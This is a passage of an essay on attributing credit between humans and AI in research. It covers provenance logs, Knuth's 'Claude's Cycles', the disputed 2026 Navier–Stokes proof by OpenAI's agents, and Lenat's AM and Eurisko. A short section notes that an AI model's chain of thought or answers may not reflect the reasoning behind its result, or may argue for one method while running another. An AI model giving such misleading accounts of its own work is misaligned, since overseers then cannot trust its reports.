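These rules would make many announcements far easier to judge, but they have two gaps. They cover how many other problems the model failed on, but not how many times it failed on the problem it eventually solved. They also apply only to results that nobody yet understands. If a mathematician fully understands the proof, AGMAI recommends the traditional path of preprint, peer review and talks, with no list of prompts. But a person can fully understand a proof without having contributed an idea to it. Woit's proposal is better here because it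 covers everyone who uses agents.

AGMAI cannot enforce its advice, and OpenAI followed only part of it a week later. Its 722 manuscripts came with compute estimates, attempt statistics and summaries of some of the reasoning, but without the prompts or the model's name, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

### Knuth's "Claude's Cycles"

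A record can also be a story. Donald Knuth, the computer scientist who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, published one in *Claude's Cycles* (2026).

The problem concerns m³ points, each with three coordinates that run from 0 to m − 1. Three one-way arrows leave every point. Each arrow raises a different coordinate by 1, or resets it to 0 if it is already m − 1. The task is to divide all the arrows into three closed tours that each visit every point exactly once. For m = 3, there are 27 points and 81 arrows, so each tour has 27 arrows. Knuth wanted a method that works for every m above 2.

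Knuth had solved the case m = 3 himself. His friend Filip Stappers then found solutions by computer for every m from 4 to 16, which made it very likely that a general method existed. Stappers also had the idea of giving the problem to Claude. He used Knuth's exact wording and told Claude to keep a record in a file called plan.md and update it "IMMEDIATELY" after every program it ran.

Claude went through 31 explorations. An online summary, also titled *Claude's Cycles*, outlines most of them. In explorations 9 to 15, Claude worked out that one kind of rule might govern all three tours. From 16 to 24, it searched by computer, found solutions for small m and looked for patterns in them. By exploration 31, it had a short set of rules. Which coordinate to raise at each step depends on the remainder when the sum of the three coordinates is divided by m, and on whether certain coordinates are at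 an end of their range.

The computer check mentioned in the summary tested the rules for odd m up to 99, but no such check can cover infinitely many cases. Knuth proved that Claude's construction works for every odd m above 1. Claude had also found solutions for m = 4, 6 and 8, but according to *Notes on Knuth's Hamiltonian Cycles Paper* (2026), a blog post, it could not generalise them and eventually "stopped writing correct programs".

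This account makes credit unusually easy to assign. Knuth posed the problem and proved the answer, Claude found the construction, and Stappers supplied evidence that the search was worthwhile and kept it going. The blogger stresses this last contribution, noting that Stappers had to restart sessions after errors and repeatedly remind Claude to document its progress, and that Claude lost the state of its search several times.

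It is still unclear whether Claude was given solved examples. The blogger says Stappers gave Claude his data up to m = 16, but Knuth says Stappers posed the question in Knuth's own words, which include no solutions. Finding the pattern would be more impressive if Claude had to find its own examples first than if it started with thirteen solved cases. Reading the prompts would quickly settle the question.

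### How logs fail, and what to do about it

The simplest way a log can fail is by missing conversations that happen away from the computer. If a colleague suggested over lunch that the chemist should worry about moist air, the idea will look like the chemist's in the log, because she typed it. A reader might suspect such a conversation if a message contains a fully formed idea with no earlier trace, or if the work changes direction after a weekend with no log entries.

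*OmniScientist* (2025), a proposed platform for human and AI scientists, tries to keep contributions from going unrecorded by sending all discussion and work through one hub. The hub records every action in a permanent ledger with the time and the participant's name. It would still miss a suggestion that a colleague made over lunch, unless the colleague made it on the platform. TRACE, an open-source tool described in UC OSPO Network's *who did the thinking*, is easier to adopt because it runs alongside whatever AI tool a researcher already uses. For each decision, it logs whether a person or the AI proposed the approach and whether anyone had asked for a proposal. It would also miss the lunch conversation. The best remedy is for someone to add an entry the same day, name the people who were present, and label it as a recollection.

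Summaries written afterwards tend to leave out dead ends and make decisions seem better reasoned than they were. Typical signs are a story with no wrong turns, or notes whose files all date from the same afternoon. Stappers's instruction to update plan.md after every run is a good safeguard, but automatic capture is better because Claude often had to be reminded. Where a summary is unavoidable, each important claim should link to the original entry.

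The model's reasoning text is more misleading because it looks like a first-hand account. Mo warns that an AI agent's answers to questions about its work may not reflect the reasoning that produced the result. People also give unreliable explanations, but Mo points out that their colleagues can question them and that they have reputations to lose. A model's chain of thought might not include the chemist's hint even though the answer depended on it. Sometimes the mismatch is visible, as when the agent argues for one method in its text but runs a program that uses another. Anyone dividing credit should treat the reasoning text as one more output of the model and give more weight to tool calls and retrieved documents. A summary of the chain of thought, which is the minimum under AGMAI, is even weaker evidence because a person or a model has chosen what to leave out.

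Some complete logs are useless because nobody can read them. Mo notes that agents can run for days or weeks, producing more than a scientist has time to review. One warning sign is that the researchers cannot answer a simple question about the run without asking an AI to search the log. Mo proposes three levels of review: automatic checks for everything, human inspection of random samples and flagged items, and a full reading for high-stakes claims.

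Random sampling is good for finding common faults but bad for finding a single decisive event. If one hint among 10,000 entries made the difference, a reader who samples 200 entries has a 2% chance of seeing it. It makes more sense to read every human message, since there are usually far fewer of them, and sample only the machine's steps. A structured ledger also helps because readers can query it, as in CreditMap's audit task.

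Another way to shorten a log is the human–AI dialog report in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*. For each turning point, the report gives the decisive quotation, lists the human and AI contributions side by side, and describes what the AI could have done better. It gives no overall percentage for the AI, on the grounds that a conceptual correction, thousands of lines of code and an author's final approval can't be measured on the same scale. The person in charge chooses beforehand whether the report describes the AI's mistakes plainly or diplomatically, and readers should know which version they are reading.

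Confidentiality is the hardest of these problems, because the reasons for secrecy are often good. A full log may contain patient data, an unfiled patent or a colleague's unpublished idea, and companies may not want to reveal their system prompts. Readers will notice blacked-out passages but may not notice that an entire session is missing. The dialog report has a privacy setting, which determines, for instance, whether ideas from a brainstorming session may appear. A hash chain is stronger, because researchers can publish the hashes of all the entries, withhold the sensitive text, and release it later for anyone to check against the hashes. They should add random characters to short entries before hashing, or an outsider could guess the contents and test the guess against the published hash. If a dispute arises before release, an independent reader can examine the full log under a confidentiality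 agreement.

### Why a complete log still does not show causes

Suppose the chemist's log is complete, accurate and short enough to read. At 10.02 she types that the material must survive moist air, and at 10.05 the model lists the formula that later works. Her requirement may have led the model to the formula, or the model may have been about to list it anyway. The log can't show which, because it doesn't record what would have happened without her requirement.

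PROV's arrows do not solve this. An arrow can record that one entity derives from another, but it expresses the judgment of whoever made the log and doesn't show what would have happened otherwise. Knuth's story has the same gap. The blogger may be right to conclude from all the reminders and restarts that Claude "needs hand-holding", but Stappers supervised the whole search, so the record includes no attempt without him.

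Mo draws on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who separated how scientists arrive at an idea from how they justify it. August Kekulé said he found the structure of benzene in a dream, but chemists accepted it because of the evidence. Mo infers that nobody has to interpret the inside of a model to justify what it discovers. This argument is sound when the question is whether a result is true, but it doesn't apply to credit. Credit depends on how the idea arose, so anyone dividing it needs to know where the idea came from.

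People may disagree about where a contribution came from even with the record in front of them. *Who Shaped What?* (2026), a study of people who edited images with AI, found that participants did not always attribute contributions at the level the provenance record captured. It suggests that future tools keep the editing history and let creators explain which decisions they consider their own. Those explanations would be useful evidence of what people intended, but not of what made the difference to the result.

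A complete log is much better at ruling out causes than at proving them. A hint sent at noon cannot have produced a formula that the model listed at ten that morning. A paper that the system never fetched did not reach it through search, although the model may have learned the paper's contents in training, before the log began. The log also preserves the exact starting point of the work, so someone can rerun it from there without one contribution and see whether the result still appears.

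## Reading a disputed record: the Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. Late the night before, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had published closely related results with Levent Alpöge, who works for OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Buckmaster also published a statement about his dealings with OpenAI, and his account differs from OpenAI's on facts that matter for credit. Neither account comes with a provenance log, so readers can only compare the two.

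### The problem and the proof

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity (internal friction) and f is any outside force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it. The second equation means the fluid can't be compressed.

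A smooth flow is one that can be differentiated any number of times. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who could settle whether a flow that starts smooth stays smooth forever or its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. Mathematicians call the second outcome a singularity, or blowup. It can't happen in real water, which is made of molecules, so the question is about the Navier–Stokes equations.

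The official description of the problem, by Charles Fefferman of Princeton, contains four statements, and a proof of any one of them settles it. Statement A is that flows with no outside force always stay smooth in infinite space, and B is that they always stay smooth in space that repeats like tiles. Statements C and D are that some smooth flow with some smooth force breaks down, in the same two settings. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove C and D.

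If the force did not have to be smooth, C would be easy. Anyone could write down a flow that blows up and define the force f as whatever makes the equation balance, but that force would normally become infinite too. The hard part is finding a flow in which the other terms become enormous but almost cancel. If the acceleration is 1,000,003 and pressure and friction supply 1,000,000, the outside force only has to supply 3. In OpenAI's solution, a vortex spirals inwards and stretches into a thin strand. Its speed grows without limit, but its energy stays finite and the outside force stays smooth.

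Using f this way is called forcing, and most experts had ignored it. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* says they usually write the problem without f because they assume it doesn't affect whether a flow blows up. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, thought it might. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how they build a flow from infinitely many layers that are each harmless alone but together produce a singularity.

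*Blowup for the Boussinesq Equations with Smooth Forcing*, one of the papers Buckmaster released, illustrates how such layers grow. The Boussinesq equations describe fluid that rises when warm and sinks when cold. The construction starts with cold, heavy fluid above warm, light fluid. A parcel that drifts upwards enters colder fluid, so buoyancy pushes it up further, and this instability amplifies the layers.

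Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the sum of all those forces may not be smooth. Córdoba (2025) and two co-authors proved blowup for the Boussinesq equations with a force that had one derivative and, in a technical sense, about 15% of a second derivative. A smooth force has infinitely many derivatives. Buckmaster and Alpöge proved blowup with a smooth force for several simpler systems, including the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. OpenAI says its agents did the same for Navier–Stokes.

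### How far anyone has checked the proof

OpenAI published a Lean version of the proof, which its model GPT-6 Astra wrote and verified in 17 hours. Lean can rule out gaps in the reasoning, but as Quanta Magazine points out, people still have to confirm that the statement in Lean means the same as the one mathematicians set out to prove. For example, if the Lean definition of a smooth force allowed a force that stopped being smooth at the moment of blowup, the theorem could be true without proving statement C. Checking a few definitions is much quicker than checking a long proof, but it requires an expert.

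That work was still going on when the latest reports on the proof's status appeared, in the days after the announcement. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* states that nobody had independently verified the proof and that the Clay Mathematics Institute had not accepted it. Plus Magazine said mathematicians were still checking and digesting the result. OpenAI does not intend to claim the institute's prize.

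There is also some doubt about whether the proof answers the question most people had in mind. Scientific American suggests that some mathematicians may see forcing as a loophole, and that nobody knows whether the argument extends to flows without a force. Statements A and B therefore remain open. But the official description deliberately includes C and D, and Fefferman, who wrote it, told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled "that the problem was solved". I prefer his reading to the loophole view, although the unforced question is still a good one.

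### Two accounts of the same days

The table sets OpenAI's post beside Buckmaster's statement.

| Date | OpenAI | Buckmaster | How they compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–22 August | Recognises the pair's priority on Euler with a force | He and Alpöge obtain blowup with smooth forcing for Boussinesq and Euler, then verify it in Lean | They agree on priority |
| 28 August | Starts training a new internal model | Says nothing about this | Only OpenAI can document it |
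| 1 September | Hears rumours that two Millennium Prize problems have been solved, and sets agents to work on all the open ones | Says OpenAI eventually agreed that its first prompt came after information about his work had reached the company | They agree on the order. Neither documents what the information was |
| 3–4 September | Mentions no contact | Emails a mathematician at OpenAI about the rumour. The reply invites details "to avoid competing" and offers computing power. A request to meet follows the next day | OpenAI leaves this out |
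| 5 September | The agents find the proof | Has no knowledge of this | Only OpenAI can document it |
| 6 September | Finishes the Lean check, then offers a joint announcement that recognises the pair's priority | Describes two calls and two offers, both of which he declined | They conflict over what OpenAI offered |
| 7 September | Says it had seen none of the pair's work before its release | Publishes the results and his statement just before midnight in New York | They agree on the date of release. Buckmaster does not know whether OpenAI used his data |

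OpenAI accepts that a rumour prompted the whole effort, so the agreement about 1 September settles that point. It is still unclear how much the rumour contained. A company that hears only that somebody has solved a Millennium problem learns that an attempt may be worth the money, while one that hears that somebody is breaking Navier–Stokes with a smooth force learns where to look. OpenAI says it realised only later that the rumour concerned Alpöge and Buckmaster. But by 6 September it believed that they had solved Navier–Stokes, and it does not say when it formed that belief.

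The timing of Buckmaster's email of 3 September may matter. OpenAI says the agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started, which puts the start on 1 September or early on 2 September. It also says a smaller group took about 50 hours to solve a version of the Euler problem, and that this success persuaded staff to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. If the Euler group started with the others, it finished on 3 or 4 September, so staff moved the agents at about the time the email arrived, or later.

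This doesn't show that the email influenced them. OpenAI gives a good reason for the move, and the email, as Buckmaster published it, doesn't mention an equation or a method. But a mathematician at OpenAI could tell from it that the rumour probably concerned a specialist in fluid equations. Knowing when the decision was made would show whether the email could have influenced it.

### The calls of 6 September

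Buckmaster spoke twice that Sunday with Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, and another OpenAI employee. By Buckmaster's account, they proposed either that he and Alpöge post their Euler result and OpenAI post Navier–Stokes the next day, or that Buckmaster alone write the Navier–Stokes paper and acknowledge that an OpenAI model had solved the problem. He says Bubeck twice said that he wanted Alpöge removed from authorship and complained that Alpöge worked at Anthropic. He also says that when he said he would go public, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?"

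OpenAI's post mentions only the offer of a joint announcement, not authorship. If Buckmaster's account is right, the second proposal was a poor way to divide credit, whatever a journal's authorship rules. It would have given sole authorship to someone who had not seen the proof and excluded his collaborator because of where the collaborator worked.

Bubeck replied to the wider allegations at a press briefing on 8 September. *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, in Scientific American, quotes him as saying, "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models." He said that OpenAI's model had solved Euler using a totally different method from the pair's. The Navier–Stokes proof, however, followed a method similar to theirs. OpenAI's post puts more weight on the differences, calling the two sides' proofs significantly different.

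The two statements are more reliable than press reports about them. An early Scientific American report attributed to Buckmaster the claim that OpenAI had finished the job "with a single prompt", but his complaint was that people had done far more than that. An AFP report in The Straits Times, *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, said he had accused OpenAI of copying the pair's approach. Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI accusé d'avoir doublé des chercheurs sur un problème mathématique hors norme*, also presented his statement as an accusation. Buckmaster does raise suspicions, but he writes that he is "not accusing anyone of anything" and that he doesn't know what OpenAI's model did.

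### What OpenAI's staff chose

According to Buckmaster, Bubeck had told Alpöge that the proof took "very little human input". Buckmaster says this turned out to be untrue during the calls, as members of OpenAI's team sent Bubeck corrections over an internal chat. OpenAI has since reported at least seven human choices.

| Choice | How it may have helped |
|---|---|
| Launching after the rumour | The rumour suggested that such problems were within reach |
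| Giving different groups different versions of the problem | Groups with C or D knew they were looking for a breakdown and could use a force |
| Adding easier problems | One of them was Euler, which led to the decision to concentrate on Navier–Stokes |
| Moving agents after the Euler result | The successful group grew to about 10,000 agents working at once |
| Prompting those agents with the Euler solution | They started with a worked example of a blowup |
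| Pooling the groups' insights through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Good ideas spread between groups, including to the one that found the proof |
| Switching to a newer version of the model | A further-trained model took over partway through |

If human input means the amount of text that people wrote, Bubeck's description is probably right. The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that models write in. Reading that much English nonstop at 250 words a minute would take over 700 years. The staff's prompts must have been a tiny fraction of that text.

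But the volume of work is a poor measure of who directed it. A one-line instruction to move thousands of agents can matter more than a million messages between them. The agents did not decide which problems to spend several million dollars on (Bubeck's estimate) or when to abandon the other Millennium problems. OpenAI deserves credit for listing these decisions, which an announcement that mentioned only 10,000 agents and 88 hours would have left out.

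In some cases, people chose to pass on mathematics that the AI had produced. The Euler solution came from the agents, and OpenAI says its follow-up prompts drew on the agents' intermediate results. It is less clear who decided which insights were "most useful", because staff used Codex to consolidate them and the post doesn't show whether anyone then edited the list.

The choice of versions matters most to the dispute. Buckmaster writes that the word "forced" was a red flag because almost nobody else he knew of was taking that route, and a model would not find it in a few days from the problem statement alone. His suspicion is understandable, but the official wording of C and D includes a smooth force, so an agent given C already has the idea of using one. OpenAI's agents could also read a cached copy of the internet, which may well have included the papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

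That answer works only if OpenAI assigned C and D, the forced versions of Navier–Stokes, from the start. Its post implies that it did, since separate groups received separate versions. But Buckmaster says he learned on the calls that work had begun on the unforced problem. He may have been hearing about Euler, since OpenAI's agents solved the unforced version of that problem. Or OpenAI may have added C and D later, in which case it would be far more important to know what staff had heard in between.

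### Who contributed what

Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa have the clearest claim to credit. Martínez-Zoroa developed the techniques in his 2021 doctoral dissertation, which Córdoba supervised, while most of the field was relying on computer simulations. By 2023 the two had made a version of the Euler equations blow up with a rough force. Fefferman calls them the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster writes that the ideas behind his own approach are theirs and that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. They have priority for the strategy, but not for the final proof. They had made the force smooth in space for a simpler system, fluid in porous material, but had not found a smooth force for Euler or Navier–Stokes. The main text of OpenAI's announcement names neither of them. The technical paper cites their work, but far fewer people will read it.

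Buckmaster and Alpöge have priority for blowup with smooth forcing in the Boussinesq and Euler equations. They share a third result, on fluid moving through porous material, with Matei Coiculescu, whom Buckmaster's statement does not mention. The paper's title, *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing*, credits the earlier blowup result to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

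They do not have priority for Navier–Stokes, because when they published, they claimed only an unverified result for a version with weaker friction. But they were probably close. In *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*, a post on his blog What's new, Terence Tao wrote that the pair had made a breakthrough without quite reaching Navier–Stokes. Quomodocumque's *Finite-time blowup* reports Tao's view that their method did not seem far from Navier–Stokes in principle.

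How much they contributed to OpenAI's proof depends on what OpenAI learned from the rumour. If OpenAI learned only that famous problems were being solved, they deserve an acknowledgement for inspiring the attempt, which OpenAI has given them. If OpenAI also got the idea of forcing from the rumour, they contributed to the method and deserve considerably more credit.

How Buckmaster and Alpöge divided their own work with AI is also poorly documented. Buckmaster says they had "a great deal of help from LLMs" (large language models), including Claude and Codex, and that the first LLM-generated proof Alpöge sent him was the most horrendous he had ever read. He attributes the programme to people and much of the proof-writing to LLMs. This sounds like a C on Google DeepMind's scale, but nobody outside the pair can check who had which idea.

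OpenAI's staff built the model and the system of agents, and made the seven choices above. They deserve praise for the engineering and for running the search well. Nothing in their account suggests that they supplied a mathematical idea, so the core of the new argument belongs to the agents. If the prompts confirm this, an A for autonomy would be defensible, but a decisive hint from a staff member would make it a C.

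Leakage would change what the proof shows about the agents' ability. On 1 September, the published forcing results for the Euler equations still used rough forces. If none of the pair's work reached the model, the agents advanced from those results to a smooth force, and also handled viscosity, in four days. If the pair's drafts did reach it, the agents may have completed only the last step.

### The data question

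Buckmaster and Alpöge had put all their drafts into OpenAI's Codex before OpenAI solved the problem. Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI whether its model had been trained on those sessions or had access to them. OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and got no answer.

OpenAI says in its post that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before the pair published it, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It adds that it can't rule out the possibility, "while unlikely", that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. This is a large exception to its denial, because de-identifying a mathematical draft removes names and account details but leaves the mathematics intact.

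The next day OpenAI went further. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes its statement to the New York Times that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts over the previous two months to have influenced the system in any way, including through training. The denial covers the drafts that would have helped OpenAI most, because the pair obtained their Euler result on 15 August, within those two months. It does not cover the earlier months of the project, and it does not mention Alpöge's prompts.

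The two statements are compatible if OpenAI excludes recent data from training but cannot trace older data. It has not explained why influence was impossible. This matters because the model was still in training during the run, and the agents switched to a newer version partway through.

Nobody has published evidence that the pair's drafts reached the model. The similarity of method is weak evidence, since both sides could have taken the method from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Stronger evidence would be an unusual detail in the model's output that had appeared only in the pair's private drafts, and there are tests for that kind of leakage. Joseph Perla, who runs a software company, told Axios that labs read users' chats and copy ideas every day, but his claim is about the industry and is little evidence about this case.

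Buckmaster says he does not know, and that seems to me the right position. OpenAI's denial deserves some weight because it is specific and would be very damaging if it proved false. But the company has a strong interest in the answer and holds nearly all the evidence. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) presents the wider issue as whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. A denial that outsiders can't check will not reassure many researchers.

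### The letter of 11 September

Three days after the announcement, 25 Fields Medalists published an open letter, which Tao posted on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They complain that AI companies treat famous problems as benchmarks, whereas mathematicians value a solution mainly for the understanding that comes with it. They do not name OpenAI or Navier–Stokes.

The letter's signatories write that companies often announce solutions in a rush, without time to isolate the new ideas or cite earlier work, and that this raises "severe attribution and plagiarism questions". They also argue that an idea conceived by AI never becomes "fully alive" unless mathematicians explain it and connect it to the rest of the subject. On this view, people contribute substantially to the last stages of a discovery by explaining it and getting it accepted, and a claim of "solved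 in 88 hours" leaves that work out.

The events of that week support the point about haste on both sides. Buckmaster apologised for the pair's Euler paper, which he called "AI slop", and said that outside pressure had forced them to release it early. But the letter offers no rule for dividing credit, so it would not help anyone decide how much of the Navier–Stokes proof to credit to Martínez-Zoroa and how much to the agents.

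Tao's signature attracted attention because he had long been optimistic about AI in mathematics. Howlett notes in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only months before. In a comment that Willison (2026) reposted, Tao warned that a rumour can now set off a massive AI effort on a problem someone else is working on, and that mathematicians may stop sharing promising ideas in response. That would also make credit harder to assign, because fewer people could confirm who had an idea first.

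In the same week as the letter, some mathematicians launched an Association for Human Mathematics, which they had been planning before the Navier–Stokes news. Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'* reported that leading mathematicians were clashing over OpenAI's solution. AGMAI's recommendations on disclosure followed later in September.

### Which records would settle what

Most of the disagreements are about facts that somebody has on file.

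| Disagreement | Record that would settle it | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the proof answer the Clay problem? | The Lean statement and its definitions, with an expert's review | Public, apart from the review |
| What did the rumour contain? | Staff messages from 1 to 5 September that mention it | OpenAI |
| Did OpenAI try the forced versions from the start? | The first prompt to each group, with its time | OpenAI |
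| Did the email of 3 September affect the move to Navier–Stokes? | The times of the Euler result, the email and the decision | OpenAI, with Buckmaster's copy of the email |
| How much direction did staff give? | Every human message, and the summaries that Codex produced | OpenAI |
| Did the agents fetch the pair's work? | The list of retrieved documents and the date of the cached internet copy | OpenAI |
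| Did training include the pair's drafts? | A list of the training data for each model version, and the data settings on the pair's accounts | OpenAI, with the pair's own account records |
| What did OpenAI offer on 6 September? | Texts, emails, notes of the calls and the internal chat | Both sides |
| What did AI contribute to the pair's own results? | Their Claude and Codex sessions | Buckmaster and Alpöge, and the two companies |

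None of these records would show whether OpenAI would have found the proof without the rumour.

The prompts would be the best place to start, because they bear on several of the questions and are short enough to read. OpenAI says it offered the pair "visibility into all of the prompts" during their discussions, but Buckmaster describes seeing only one. Publishing the full set with timestamps would settle that disagreement too.

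## Finding the human choices built in before the run

Even if OpenAI published every prompt, readers would not see the choices people made before writing them. Someone has to pick the problem, put it in a form a computer can work on, write the program that scores the answers and decide how much computing to pay for. A run with no human messages can therefore still involve a great deal of human direction.

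Suppose the chemist leaves an agent searching for electrolytes overnight. Before starting the run, she adds a filter that discards sulphides, because she knows many of them break down in moist air. The run's log contains no message from her, but the filter narrows the search as a hint would.

### An inventory of the setup

Seven parts of a setup can carry direction of this kind.

| Item | What to find out |
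|---|---|
| Problem choice | Who picked the problem, and which others did they try or reject? |
| Representation | What form was the problem in when the system received it, and what had people already left out? |
| Scoring function | Who wrote the rule that ranks candidates? Does it reward only success, or also resemblance to an expected answer? |
| Worked examples | Which solved cases did the system start with? (Anthropic's enzyme search had five.) |
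| Tools | Which programs could the system use, and how much of the answer can they produce without it? |
| Prompt | Does it only state a goal, or does it also name methods and warn of mistakes? |
| Compute budget | How much computing did people allow, and who could extend it? |

For each item, it helps to know whether the choice would suit many problems or only this one, and whether people made it before or after seeing earlier runs. If someone rewrites a scoring rule after five failed runs, the new rule reflects what they learned, even if they don't intervene in the sixth run. The change may appear in the version history of the setup files, but it won't appear in the log of the sixth run.

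### AM and the step to numbers

The early discovery programs are good cases to practise on, because people have argued about their setups for decades. In 1976 Douglas Lenat, a doctoral student at Stanford, presented AM, a program for exploring mathematics. It started with simple concepts about sets, along with 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb for proposing new concepts and judging which are interesting. AM had no fixed goal, but it arrived at numbers, prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

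Lenat writes in *Evaluating AM* (1978), a chapter of his thesis, that all these discoveries came from "totally unguided runs". Of the 200 or so concepts AM defined, he considered about 130 reasonable to explore and two dozen significant.

Some of AM's steps look like fair results of general rules. One heuristic was to define the overlap between two concepts whenever some, but not all, examples of one were also examples of the other. Haase's *Discovery Systems* (1987) explains how this led to primes. Some numbers have factors that form a pair, such as 1 and 7 for 7. AM collected the numbers with this property, which are the primes.

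The step from sets to numbers is more suspicious. Lenat had given AM a test for whether two lists are equal, and AM loosened it into a test for whether they have the same length. A heuristic called Canonize then replaced every item in a list with the symbol T, so that any list of three items became (T, T, T). Lenat named these rows of Ts "Numbers". Haase points out that AM used Canonize only this once, and that Lenat supplied the connection between these rows and the idea of number. Canonize was supposedly a general rule, but because AM used it only at the most important step of the run, it looks a lot like a hint, whether or not Lenat meant it as one.

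Lenat knew that his heuristics might "unconsciously encode a path" to an idea that he or the program's user already knew, so he counted an idea as new only if neither of them had known it beforehand. Two ideas passed this test. One was a definition of numbers with unusually many divisors, which Srinivasa Ramanujan turned out to have proposed in 1915. The other was a way to approximate angles by adding two angles of prime degree. Lenat also reports that AM "would just sit there" without its heuristics, and that removing the single concept of equality could stop it from reaching numbers.

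Ritchie and Hanna (1984) criticised how Lenat had reported his program AM, which they found could not have run on the published rules alone. One rule applied to expressions that were "structurally similar", but Lenat had not defined similarity. Others depended on what AM had done earlier, which the simple rule format could not express. The missing details must have been in the code, so procedures that Lenat wrote but did not describe may have contributed to AM's discoveries.

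Another rule raised the priority of any concept the user had recently mentioned. This should have had no effect in an unguided run, but the user sometimes renamed AM's concepts while it was running. If typing a name counted as mentioning the concept, the user was unintentionally steering the program.

Lenat conceded that he had combined some of the rules into large pieces of code, so AM really had about 150 rules, some of them very big. But he maintained that he had described the control structure accurately, and that the undocumented tricks concerned programming in Lisp, the language he used, and had nothing specifically to do with mathematics.

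That defence led Lenat and Brown to acknowledge the important role of representation in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, which appeared in the same journal issue as the critique. AM stored each concept as a short Lisp program and made new concepts by altering the code. Lisp is so close to mathematics that a small change to a program for one mathematical idea often produces a program for another. For example, deleting the part of an equality test that compares the items in two lists can leave a test of whether the lists have the same length.

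When Lenat applied the same kinds of changes to heuristics written in Lisp, the results were almost always useless. AM therefore succeeded partly because of a language that Lenat had not chosen for that purpose, and an inventory of only deliberate hints would have left that language out.

Nobody established at the time how much each part of the setup had contributed. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure for this reason, even though its behaviour was interesting and novel. *Learning from AM* (Ritchie, 1991) noted that very little later work had built on the apparent breakthrough. Some checks are now possible because enthusiasts found the programs in Stanford's public archives, as *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* describes.

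### Eurisko's fleet

Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could also invent new heuristics. Its best-known success came in Trillion Credit Squadron, a futuristic naval wargame in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet. Lenat reports in *EURISKO* that the program's fleet won the American national tournament in 1981. It won again in 1982, after the organisers changed the rules. Nobody connected with the program had played the game before the first tournament.

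Before the run, Lenat added 146 concepts by hand, covering weapons, kinds of damage and the conduct of a battle, along with three heuristics for managing simulations. He also supplied a starting fleet. Eurisko altered this fleet, pitted the new versions against each other and turned the lessons into design rules. It ran for 1,300 hours and, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, simulated some 10,000 battles. About every 12 machine hours, Lenat reviewed the output, removed heuristics he thought were invalid and rewarded those he liked.

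Lenat divided the credit "about 60/40%" in his own favour and added that neither he nor Eurisko could have won alone. He gave this figure right after describing his morning reviews and didn't say whether his 60% included credit for the 146 concepts and the starting fleet. In *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor argues that even 40% is probably too much for Eurisko. The contributor writes that Lenat was promoting his software and probably won the game himself, using Eurisko for tedious calculations.

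The fleets themselves are evidence that Eurisko contributed, even though Lenat had an incentive to credit it. The starting fleet had twenty large, fairly fast ships, each with one enormous gun, and most of the human entrants brought something similar. Eurisko's winning fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with large numbers of small missiles.

The fleet also included one tiny, unarmoured ship that was almost impossible to hit. In an earlier simulation, a lifeboat had been the only survivor on its side because no enemy weapon could hit it, and Eurisko had turned this accident into a design rule. The ship helped decide the final. Lenat pointed out to his opponent that it could hold the line indefinitely while the rest of the fleet made repairs, and the opponent surrendered without fighting.

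The setup pointed towards twenty giants, so it is unlikely to have contained this answer. Comparing the starting point with the result is a good way to estimate how much of the answer came from the setup. But this comparison can't separate Eurisko's contribution from that of Lenat's reviews, because he was choosing among its heuristics throughout.

### BACON's tidy table

BACON, which Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and their colleagues developed from the late 1970s, searched for laws in columns of numbers. If two quantities rose together, it calculated their ratio, and if one rose as the other fell, it calculated their product. When a result stayed constant, BACON reported a law.

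Three imaginary planets are enough to show how it recovered Kepler's third law.

| | Planet 1 | Planet 2 | Planet 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the sun, D | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Time to complete an orbit, P | 1 | 8 | 27 |
| D/P | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| D²/P | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| D³/P² | 1 | 1 | 1 |

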